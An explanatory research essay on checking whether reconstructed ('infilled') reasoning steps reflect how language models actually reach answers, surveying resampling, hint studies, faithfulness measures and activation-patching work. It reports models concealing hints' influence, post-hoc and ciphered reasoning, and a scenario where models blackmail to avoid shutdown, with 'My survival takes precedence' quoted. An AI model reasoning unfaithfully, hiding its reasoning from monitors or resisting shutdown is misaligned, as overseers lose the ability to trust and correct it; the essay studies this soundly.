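Deleting the whole method is a harder test, but the match rate needs a baseline. When the imaginary model reaches 95 in a written sum, it carries about 69% of the time, rounds 20% and recalls 10%. An infiller that always carries would match the deleted route 69% of the time. A perfect sampler from the posterior would match only about 53% of the time (0.69² + 0.20² + 0.10²), because it sometimes rounds where the original carried. So a match rate well above 53% suggests that the infiller favours the most common route. A researcher can measure this baseline without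 knowing the probabilities by checking how often two independent written solutions that reach 95 use the same route.

A rate well below the baseline is a failure, because there is little reason to trust a method on unwritten routes if it can't restore the ones the model wrote down. A rate close to the baseline supports using the infills to infer what the model would have written, as long as the overall mix of routes also matches.

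Some solutions have no good step to restore. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, stopped models at many points in their solutions to competition problems and sampled 128 continuations from each point to estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer. In 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct solutions and 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's, the chance stayed near zero until very late and then jumped. The researchers link these jumps to lucky guesses. In one case, a small Qwen3 model wrote that its reasoning didn't support its answer. An infiller given the correct answer might fill such a gap with a proper derivation, which would be better mathematics than the model's own text but a false account of how the model reached the answer.

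### Replacing a step and letting the model continue

Restoring a step doesn't show that the answer depended on it. To find out, a researcher can replace the step and let the model carry on. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they:

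1. generated 100 continuations that started just after the sentence;
2. generated 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place;
3. discarded those in which the new sentence was too similar in meaning to the old one;
4. calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers.

The result is called the sentence's counterfactual importance. Suppose a written sum contains "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5", with no mention of the carry. After this sentence, 20 of 100 continuations reach 95 and the other 80 reach 85. When the model writes a different sentence there, 94% of continuations reach 95 and the other 6% reach 85. The divergence is 0.94 ln(0.94/0.20) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.80), or about 1.3 nats. If the original sentence had included the carry, and 96 continuations had reached 95, the divergence would be less than 0.01 nats.

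Other researchers had interrupted models after each sentence and forced them to answer. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations seemed to matter most. With resampling, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more, since a model that has settled on a plan will usually do the same calculations. Infills could understate this doubt, because a model that already has the answer has less reason to express it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that a model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt hinted at an answer.

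Forced answers can still show when a model settles on its final answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses them to sort the steps of a solution by whether the model has, at that point, no confident answer, a confident answer that it later drops, or its final answer. Replacing a step written after the model has settled is unlikely to change much.

If replacing a step doesn't change the answer, the step may still have mattered in the original run. The model may write the same idea again a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues kept replacing the idea until it no longer reappeared, and counted the replacements. A capable model may also find another way to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of evaluating a logical expression, where a strong model can restart from any step and still get the correct answer.

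The replacement text can also mislead. Macar and colleagues tried to stop models from blackmailing and whistleblowing by inserting sentences into their reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, while sentences with similar meanings that the model wrote at that point sometimes stopped the behaviour completely. An infilled step may be as out of place as a handwritten one, because the model was given the answer when it wrote the step. Before inserting the step, a researcher should check how probable it is given only the preceding text.

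The researcher should also remove any statement of the answer from the infill. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a finished chain of reasoning tend to copy an answer stated in it instead of following the steps. A model given the infill "36 + 60 = 96, and 96 − 1 = 95" might therefore answer 95 only because the text contains 95.

If replacing a written step changes the answer, the answer depended on that text in that run. When the model answers directly, it writes no steps for the answer to depend on. If it gives the same answer after an infill is inserted, this shows that it can use the infill, but not that it took those steps when it answered directly.

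### Comparing direct answers with written ones

In this test, the model answers the same questions twice, once directly and once after writing a middle without seeing the answer. If the middles describe how the model answers directly, the two sets of answers should have similar accuracy and similar mistakes.

Suppose the model gets 40% of a set of harder sums right when it answers directly and 96% right when it writes out its working. If a share s of its direct answers came from the written routes, carried out as reliably as in writing, at least 0.96s of all the direct answers would be right. Since only 40% are right, s is at most 0.40 / 0.96, or about 42%. The written routes, as the model carries them out in writing, therefore don't describe how it reaches most of its direct answers.

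The gap can be much larger. In one experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins*, a model answered 2% of problems correctly from the question alone. When the researchers supplied the steps of a correct solution one by one, accuracy rose to 5%, 27%, 53% and 77% after the first four steps, and reached 99% only with the complete solution. On those problems, a fluent infill between question and answer would describe steps the model could rarely carry out without having them written down.

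The model might still follow the written route silently but make more mistakes. We can test this by examining its mistakes. The counts below are invented, and collecting 120 written mistakes at an error rate of 4% would take about 3,000 sums.

| Mistake | Direct answers | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ten too low | 10 | 84 |
| Exactly ten too high | 11 | 6 |
| Wrong by one or two | 71 | 18 |
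| Other | 28 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

When the model writes out its steps, most of its mistakes are missed carries. Its direct answers are ten too low no more often than ten too high, which was the condition for rejecting the claim that it adds the units first and carries. If the model does carry when answering directly, it makes different kinds of mistakes than when it writes out the steps.

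Similar results would be weaker evidence. If the model missed carries both ways, it might be carrying silently, or it might have memorised sums from texts whose writers had missed carries. Getting the same answer to an individual question with and without reasoning is even weaker evidence, though researchers have sometimes taken it as a sign that the reasoning is post hoc. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found matching answers mostly on questions where the model already held a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its beliefs were weak. A researcher should therefore compare questions on which the model is about equally confident.

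### Changing the input

An infilled middle often implies what the model would do if the question were slightly different. If the middle gives a fact as the reason for the answer, changing that fact should change the answer. Pres and colleagues describe this as a kind of self-consistency, in which a model's description of itself must agree with its behaviour on related inputs.

The prediction has to be better than one made without the middle. "Dallas is in Texas" implies that replacing Dallas with Oakland will change the answer to Sacramento, but anyone could predict that from the question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess first without the explanation and then with it, as Mayne and colleagues did. The score that Mayne and colleagues use is the share of the achievable improvement that the explanation provides:

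gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right on 60 of 100 changed questions without the middle and 72 with it. The gain is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. If an unrelated model's middle raises the number correct to 71, the gain is 0.275, and most of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues found a case in which two plausible middles lead to different predictions. They gave Gemma-3-27B code containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by a parameter called max, rounds down and adds a parameter called min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the result is from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

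In one infill, the model might take the names max and min as the limits of the range. In another, it might work out 0 to 9 correctly and then add the 2 only to the lower end. Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters a and b, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, and the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. This supports the infill about the names, because an arithmetic slip should still have appeared after the renaming, but it doesn't show how the names affected the calculation.

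Mayne and colleagues found a case where GPT-5.2's explanation clearly didn't match its behaviour. The model had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Depending on the model giving the explanations, about 5% to 15% of them led all five predictor models to the wrong answer.

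Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a gain of 35.6%, but even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved only 77.8%. It is better to sample each version of a question many times and predict how often the model gives each answer. The edit should also change only one thing, since a longer or oddly worded question can change the answer for other reasons.

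### Planting a hidden cause

The other tests look for an unknown cause. A researcher can also supply one, by adding a hint that changes the answer:

1. Ask multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option.
2. Keep the cases in which the hint moved the model to that option.
3. Give the infiller the question, including the hint, and the model's answer.
4. Record whether the infilled middle mentions the hint.

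Researchers have mainly used this design on reasoning that models write before they answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggested answers and other biasing features changed models' answers without being mentioned as an influence in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

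In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied with the kind of hint.

| What the hint said | Share of affected cases that acknowledged it |
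|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

These rates depend partly on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same responses another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A model might therefore mention a hint more often when it fills a gap in its reasoning than when it fills one in its reply.

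Infills also need a control that these mention rates don't provide, because the hint is in the infiller's context and the infiller may mention it whether or not it affected the answer. Suppose 40 of 100 infills mention the professor when the hint changed the answer, and 38 of 100 do so when the model would have chosen that option anyway. Mentions would then give almost no information about whether the hint influenced the answer. Rates of 80% and 10% would be much better evidence that infills can pick out this kind of cause.

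The judge also needs different rules for infills. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) instructs its judge to count "it seems to be the expected answer" as awareness of a hint. In an infill, that phrase could refer to the suffix, which also shows the answer. Counting only mentions of something specific to the hint, such as the professor, would be safer.

The hint studies give some reason to expect infills to leave out the real cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes the closest case, in which researchers put an answer in the prompt and asked models to justify their choice. The models usually chose that answer and argued for it, but their justifications almost never mentioned the hint's influence.

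However, the studies don't report how often infills mention the hint, and leaving it out means something different in an infill than in reasoning written before the answer. Such reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a case in which the model reinterpreted an electrical path as a physical path that had to stay clear, which led it to the hinted option. Macar and colleagues copied progressively longer portions of such reasoning into prompts without the hint. The share of hinted answers generally rose gradually, so the bias was spread across many sentences. An infill can contain a similarly strained argument, but it can't have passed the hint's influence on to the answer, because the answer already existed.

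Passing this test also has limited value. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. A planted hint is an unusually obvious cause, so an infiller that mentions one may still miss causes that nobody planted.

Researchers can also insert a cause into the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts reasons for leaving something out of an answer, for example that Einstein's name "has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups". A researcher could insert such a reason, keep the cases where the model then omits Einstein, delete the reason and infill the gap. The researcher would know both the deleted text and its effect on the answer.

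### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Hints have to suit the task. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures for any task, based on whether the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning. Write P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
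- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0. Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a chain that ends in the answer may be sufficient even if the model took the answer directly from the prompt.

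Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by having a separate model predict the answer from the reasoning. For the other two, they compare the model's normal answer probabilities with its probabilities when they block its access to the prompt or to the reasoning:

completeness gap = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

necessity = D_KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

If the model reaches its answer through the reasoning, the completeness gap should be small and the necessity score large. Suppose a model assigns the answer 95 a probability of 0.96 given the question and a middle, and 0.40 given only the question. If we count all wrong answers as one outcome, the necessity score is 0.96 log₂(0.96/0.40) + 0.04 log₂(0.04/0.60), or about 1.06 bits. If the model instead assigns 95 a probability of 0.95 from the question alone, the necessity score for the same middle is about 0.002 bits.

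The researchers also used gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's representation of each token. Computing gradients requires the model's weights. Without the weights, deleting text can approximate blocking the model's access to it, as long as the model's interface returns answer probabilities.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues took questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. Sufficiency and the gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity score described above reversed the ranking. The completeness gap also became unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer.

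As with probabilistic anchoring, an infill can score well on sufficiency just by stating the answer. Necessity can't apply to the original direct answer, because the infill didn't exist when the model gave it. If the infill scores high on necessity in a new run, that shows it helps the model in that run.

### An agent's missing reason

In this invented example, an agent deleted backups to free up disk space but logged no reason for choosing them. The same model fills the gap with "These backups are more than a year old and copies exist elsewhere." This implies that the agent would have kept recent backups, or backups with no copies. A researcher can test that by rerunning the agent in a copy of the environment with disposable files.

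| Change to the environment | Runs that delete the backups, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Backups dated last week | 88 |
| No copies elsewhere | 91 |
| Another folder made the largest | 12 |

The size of the folder makes a large difference, but the two facts in the infilled motive make almost none. The researcher should also vary the agent's standing instructions, because a cause there may not look like a motive. Karvonen and colleagues found a model that had made up a file name for a tool call because of a rule in its system prompt to respond with "NO other text". Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Someone filling a gap in that log would probably have written about the file, not the rule.

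Even a motive that a model writes down may have little effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Some of the reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Self-preservation would have been an easy and convincing motive to infill, but removing these sentences changed the final decisions very little, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. The sentences also stopped reappearing after about one to four replacements. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

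With only the log and the infill, the researcher could write:

- Supported: "Given the instruction and the deletion, this model can produce the explanation that the backups were old and duplicated, and the log doesn't contradict it."
- Not supported: "The agent deleted the backups because it had judged them old and duplicated."

The reruns in the table count against the second claim. They instead support the claim that the agent tends to delete the largest folder in this environment. That claim describes the agent's behaviour across many runs, but does not show how it compared the folders in the logged run.

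## Testing the completion against the model's activations

Behavioural tests can't show how the agent picked the largest folder, or what a model computed to get 95. To find out, a researcher has to record the activations while the model answers, look for the value that the infilled completion mentions, and change that value to see whether the answer changes with it. This requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can do it only with open models.

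No published study appears to directly compare infilled steps with internal steps confirmed in this way, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have worked out parts of some computations, and we can estimate what the infilled steps would have been.

### Reading a value and changing it

The logit lens applies the model's output layer early. If h_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ and W_U for the matrix that normally turns the final activations into token scores, the calculation is:

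scores_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

If "Texas" gets the highest score halfway through the network on the Dallas prompt, this suggests that the model represents the state at that point. The lens needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers store information in the format the last layer expects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the formats can differ a lot. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output, so it can miss the intermediate steps that a researcher wants to see.

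A probe learns from labelled examples. To look for Texas, the researcher would record activations on many prompts about cities, label each with its state, and train a simple classifier to predict the label. A flexible classifier can find patterns in almost anything, so it helps to train a second probe on random labels. If the first probe is right 90% of the time and the second 60%, only the 30-point difference counts in the first probe's favour.

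Neither method shows that the model uses the value. A probe may correctly predict from the activations whether 36 + 59 needs a carry, but the activations also contain the digits 6 and 9, so the probe may have learned to add them itself. The activations may also contain information that no later layer uses. "Texas" could score highly just because texts about Dallas often mention it, even if the model recalled "Austin" directly.

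Activation patching tests whether the value matters:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as the one about Oakland, and save the activations that seem to encode the state.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt and overwrite the matching activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the model finish and check whether it answers "Sacramento".
4. Repeat with a control, such as random activations of the same size.

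"Sacramento" is much better evidence than some other wrong answer, because damage to almost any part of a network can change what it outputs.

A researcher can also remove a value instead of replacing it. In amnesic probing, w is the direction along which a probe reads the value, and the software subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

h_new = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the model now fails, its answer depended on something the researcher removed. If it still succeeds, it may have a second copy of the value or another way to compute the answer.

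### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others on the Dallas prompt and grouped related ones. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut to the answer operates alongside these two steps.

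The graph describes the replacement model, so "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests it by suppressing one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged but weakened the features that promote naming a capital. When the features that promote naming a capital were themselves suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

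They then analysed the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they activated these in the Dallas run and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

An infill would almost certainly include the fact that Dallas is in Texas, though this is an inference, since the study didn't involve infilling. The infill would then contain a step that the model uses, but it would be incomplete because it would leave out the shortcut. The study's result also fits what Shalev Merin found when he replaced the country in Qwen2.5-7B's activations, so this kind of step isn't unique to one model.

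### How it adds 36 and 59

According to Anthropic's plain-language companion to the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two. For example, if the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. An infill would probably give the same steps, since worked sums in books and on websites usually do. If this inference is right, the infill would be correct arithmetic and typical of what the model writes, but wrong about how the model got the answer.

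The infill would be partly right. The carrying and parallel methods both work out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, so a probe for the last digit would succeed whichever one the model used. But carrying gets the tens digit by adding the 1 carried from the units, whereas the parallel method gets it from the rough estimate.

A patch could in principle distinguish a model that carries from one that combines a last digit with a separate estimate of the sum. Suppose a researcher copies only the activations representing the last digits of 31 + 52 into the run on 36 + 59. A model that carries would add 1 and 2, have nothing to carry, and answer 83. A model that uses an estimate would still place the sum between 88 and 97, so it would answer 93. In practice, it is difficult to change the last digits without disturbing the estimate.

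Both findings come from a method with known gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original. It also takes the original's attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't explain why the model moved information from one position to another. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checks the method by running it on a mechanism that researchers already understand. In the Dallas case, the best evidence is the change to "Sacramento", because it happened in the original model's output.

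### Direct answers that take several steps

Dallas is an easy case, and models don't always finish both steps. *Reading Between the Dots* summarises earlier work on questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that models identify the singer internally, but found weaker evidence for the second step, finding his mother. Biran and colleagues located the first step in early layers and the second in later ones. They then copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model had more layers left to compute the answer. This corrected up to 66% of the answers it had got wrong.

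So for many of those wrong answers, the model seems to have had the information it needed but too few layers left to use it. An infill for such an answer might read "The singer is Stevie Wonder" and then name the wrong mother. The first sentence could match the activations, but the one naming the mother would present an unfinished lookup as a mistaken fact.

Extra tokens can also let a model do more computation, even if the tokens are meaningless. When Ryan Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions rose from 18% to 34%.

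### Decoding what happens over filler tokens

*Reading Between the Dots*, from July 2026, studies this effect in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The researchers put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet after each question and compared accuracy with and without them.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
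| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | A chain of values with invented names | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

For sums of two facts, the logit lens showed the first fact over the early dots and the second over later ones. When the model answered correctly, the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both facts usually still appeared but the total did not. In those cases, the model had retrieved both numbers, for example 74 for tungsten and 6 for carbon, but failed to add them. An infill written to fit the wrong answer might instead give carbon the wrong atomic number, which would make the addition correct and wrongly place the error in the lookup.

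To test whether the model used these values, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. In each pair, they copied only the key-value cache for the dots from the first question to the second. This cache stores information that later positions read through attention. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

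In the system of equations, the transplant changed 35% of answers, but only 6% of all answers became the source question's answer. Most of the changes damaged the computation without redirecting it. The best evidence that particular values matter comes from the sums of two facts. Transplanting 50 dots improved the source answer's rank by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens could best read the first fact improved it by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 positions improved it by 12 places.

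A gain in accuracy from filler wouldn't by itself show any of this. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points, but the effect depended on the filler, task and model. In Qwen3-235B, the fillers that did the most harm with no worked examples in the prompt were among the most helpful with five or ten.

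In one of Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication tests, filler still helped when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to the question, so those positions can't have held steps of that multiplication. The researchers suggest that filler may sometimes help by changing where the model attends or by shifting the position of the answer. An infilled completion that explained such a gain as hidden working would describe steps that didn't take place at the filler positions.

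In an older experiment, *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter model on number puzzles, some with written steps and some with filler in their place. In the last layer, the filler token usually ranked first and a token from the hidden steps often ranked second, so he recovered the steps by outputting the highest-ranked token that wasn't filler. But the model then read each recovered token as part of its input, so after the first one it was no longer working over filler alone. Because it had also learned to write these steps in training, the recovered text may be partly what the model would write rather than what it had computed.

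### Answers the model has settled on before it reasons

A model's activations may already contain its answer before it starts reasoning in writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, from March 2026, tested this in five models with up to 9 billion parameters, using questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The researchers recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning, averaged them separately for examples that ended in "yes" and examples that ended in "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe.

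The probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks but lower on logical deduction. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.999 for spotting anachronisms and 0.878 for logical deduction. Written reasoning raised the same model's accuracy by only 0.4 points on anachronisms, compared with 24.2 points on logical deduction. The probe did worse where the model needed to work out the answer in writing, which is what one would expect if the probe detects a decision the model makes before writing out its reasoning.

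The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote, to push it towards the opposite answer. This changed more answers than adding a random direction of equal strength at right angles to the probe's. In one example, the push made the model write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then call an implausible sentence plausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it.

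The push on the activations continued while the model wrote its final answer, so part of its effect may have been directly on the choice of answer. In the one reasoning model tested, a probe could predict the answer with some success, but pushing the activations rarely changed it. The evidence is therefore stronger for ordinary models on simple questions than for models trained to reason at length.

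This complicates the comparison between infilled and written reasoning. When a model has already settled on its answer, its chain of thought is close to an infilled completion, since it leads to an ending that the activations already contain. An infill could match that reasoning sentence for sentence, and both could leave out how the model reached its answer. In the Messi case, the researchers changed the answer by adding numbers to the activations, but the model's text gave a reason about basketball.

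### Turning activations into sentences

Some parts of a computation may be easier to put into words than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines this and introduces the Jacobian lens. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's final activations at the same and later positions, averaged over many prompts. The lens yields tokens that the current activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

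This affects what an infill can contain. The model may be able to put its representation of Texas into words easily, but not a rough estimate between 88 and 97. That could help explain why it describes carrying instead, though this explanation of the sum is speculative. The lens selects contents by their effect on the model's words, and an infill consists of the model's words, so some agreement between the two could come from that alone. The researcher would therefore still have to patch the value.

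The lens also reads out one token at a time. If it shows "photo", the model could be representing photoperiodism, photography or something else. Researchers often use a language model to decide which.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a simple cipher. They used the logit lens to recover English words from its activations, then used an 8-billion-parameter model to turn those words into a readable paragraph. One task was to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. If the recovered words were "woman", "space" and "California", the smaller model could add Sally Ride from its own knowledge, even if the larger model's activations contained no trace of her.

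That step also fills gaps, but it works from scattered words instead of a prefix and suffix. Fang and Marks could check the result against the original reasoning, which they recovered by undoing the cipher, but when a model answers directly there is no written reasoning to compare with.

*Reading Between the Dots* measures the same effect. For each example, a judge model was given the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler positions, but not the question or the answer, and asked to guess the hidden values. For sums of two facts on DeepSeek V3, both values were among the top two number tokens in 35.2% of examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge, identified both values in 82.3%.

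When the researchers removed everything except numbers from the list, the judge's score fell to 36.4%, so the judge had been using words such as element names to choose between numbers. When they left the words in but replaced the two true values with random numbers, the judge still scored 39.2%. It presumably worked out some atomic numbers from the element names, and so gave correct answers that weren't in the list.

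Models trained to describe activations directly have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues report that such a model can reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and then infer a likely explanation from the prompt. If it outputs "Texas" after reconstructing a question about Dallas, it has inferred the answer from the text, as any infiller would. Researchers should therefore score the decoded tokens and use the generated sentences only as a reading aid.

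### A protocol for the comparison

A study of infilled steps could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Fix the candidate steps.** Besides the claim and its rival routes, write down the wordings that will count as a match for each step. Include questions that the model may answer from memory, so that the expected step isn't always present.
2. **Infill without the activations.** Use self-infilling, with an unrelated model as a control. Whoever marks the middles shouldn't know what the activations show.
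3. **Decode.** Look for each step in the activations from the original direct answer, because the infilling run is a different computation. Choose the layers, positions and thresholds on a separate set of questions.
4. **Patch.** Replace the decoded step with one from another question, and predict the new answer in advance. Compare the result with a random replacement.
5. **Score.** Count a step as present only if the researcher can read it and the patch changes the answer as predicted. Then compare how often it is present when the infill names it and when the infill doesn't.

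The order matters because a researcher who has just read "Dallas is in Texas" will easily see Texas in a list of 50 tokens. Lindsey and colleagues took a similar precaution by labelling and grouping their features before measuring the effect of suppressing them.

For the sum, "6 + 9 ends in 5" would be a poor candidate step because both routes include it. The candidate should be the effect of the carry on the tens digit.

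### Scoring an invented study

Suppose a researcher follows this protocol on 200 questions. The expected step appears in the infill for 190 questions, in the activations for 110, and in both for 105.

| | Step present in activations | Step not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infill names the step | 105 | 85 | 190 |
| Infill doesn't name it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The infills named the obvious step nearly every time, whether or not the researcher found it in the model's activations. They named it in 105 of the 110 questions where the researcher found it (95.5%) and in 85 of the 90 where the researcher didn't (94.4%). The 95.5% alone is therefore not evidence that the infills reflect the steps the model used.

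When an infill names the step, the step is present in the activations for 105 of 190 questions (55.3%), compared with 110 of 200 (55.0%) across all questions. Reading the infill improves the estimate by 0.3 percentage points. If the infills and activations were unrelated, we would expect the step to appear in both for 190 × 110 / 200 = 104.5 questions, and the study found 105.

The step was present in five of the ten questions where the infill didn't name it, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. More questions of the same kind would mostly add to the top row, so it would be better to add questions on which the infills are likely to differ from one another.

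Suppose another infilling method names the step in only 115 questions, and 100 of those are among the 110 where it is present. It misses ten of the steps the model used, twice as many as before. But when it names a step, the step is present 87% of the time, compared with 12% when it doesn't, so its infills would be worth reading even though they name the expected step much less often.

### What a failed decoding does not prove

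For some of the 90 questions in the "not found" column, the model may have done the step somewhere the researcher didn't look. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, and interfering with them affected the last word only when done there. A researcher who examined only the words of the second line would have concluded that the model didn't plan the rhyme.

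They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, either the model hadn't planned or the replacement model had no features for the planned words, and the method couldn't distinguish these cases.

The value may also be in a form that the method can't read. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, and it misses anything that doesn't resemble a token or that the model encodes in its attention patterns. A simple probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. In the agent example, "largest" might show up as a token, but no single word expresses the judgement that copies exist elsewhere. Seeing only "largest" through the lens therefore doesn't rule out the other reason.

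A patch can fail for similar reasons. If the model holds the state in two places and the researcher replaces only one, the model can still use the other to answer "Austin". A negative result is more convincing if the patch covers every place the value could have passed through, as in Shalev Merin's arithmetic test.

Suppose the test in the invented study misses one in five of the steps the model uses, equally often whether or not the infill names them. The step would then be present in about 138 questions instead of 110. It would be present in 69.1% of the questions where the infill names it and 68.8% of all questions, so the researcher would still learn almost nothing from the infill about whether the model uses the step. The infills would look better only if the missed steps were mostly ones they had named, and checking that would require a more sensitive test.
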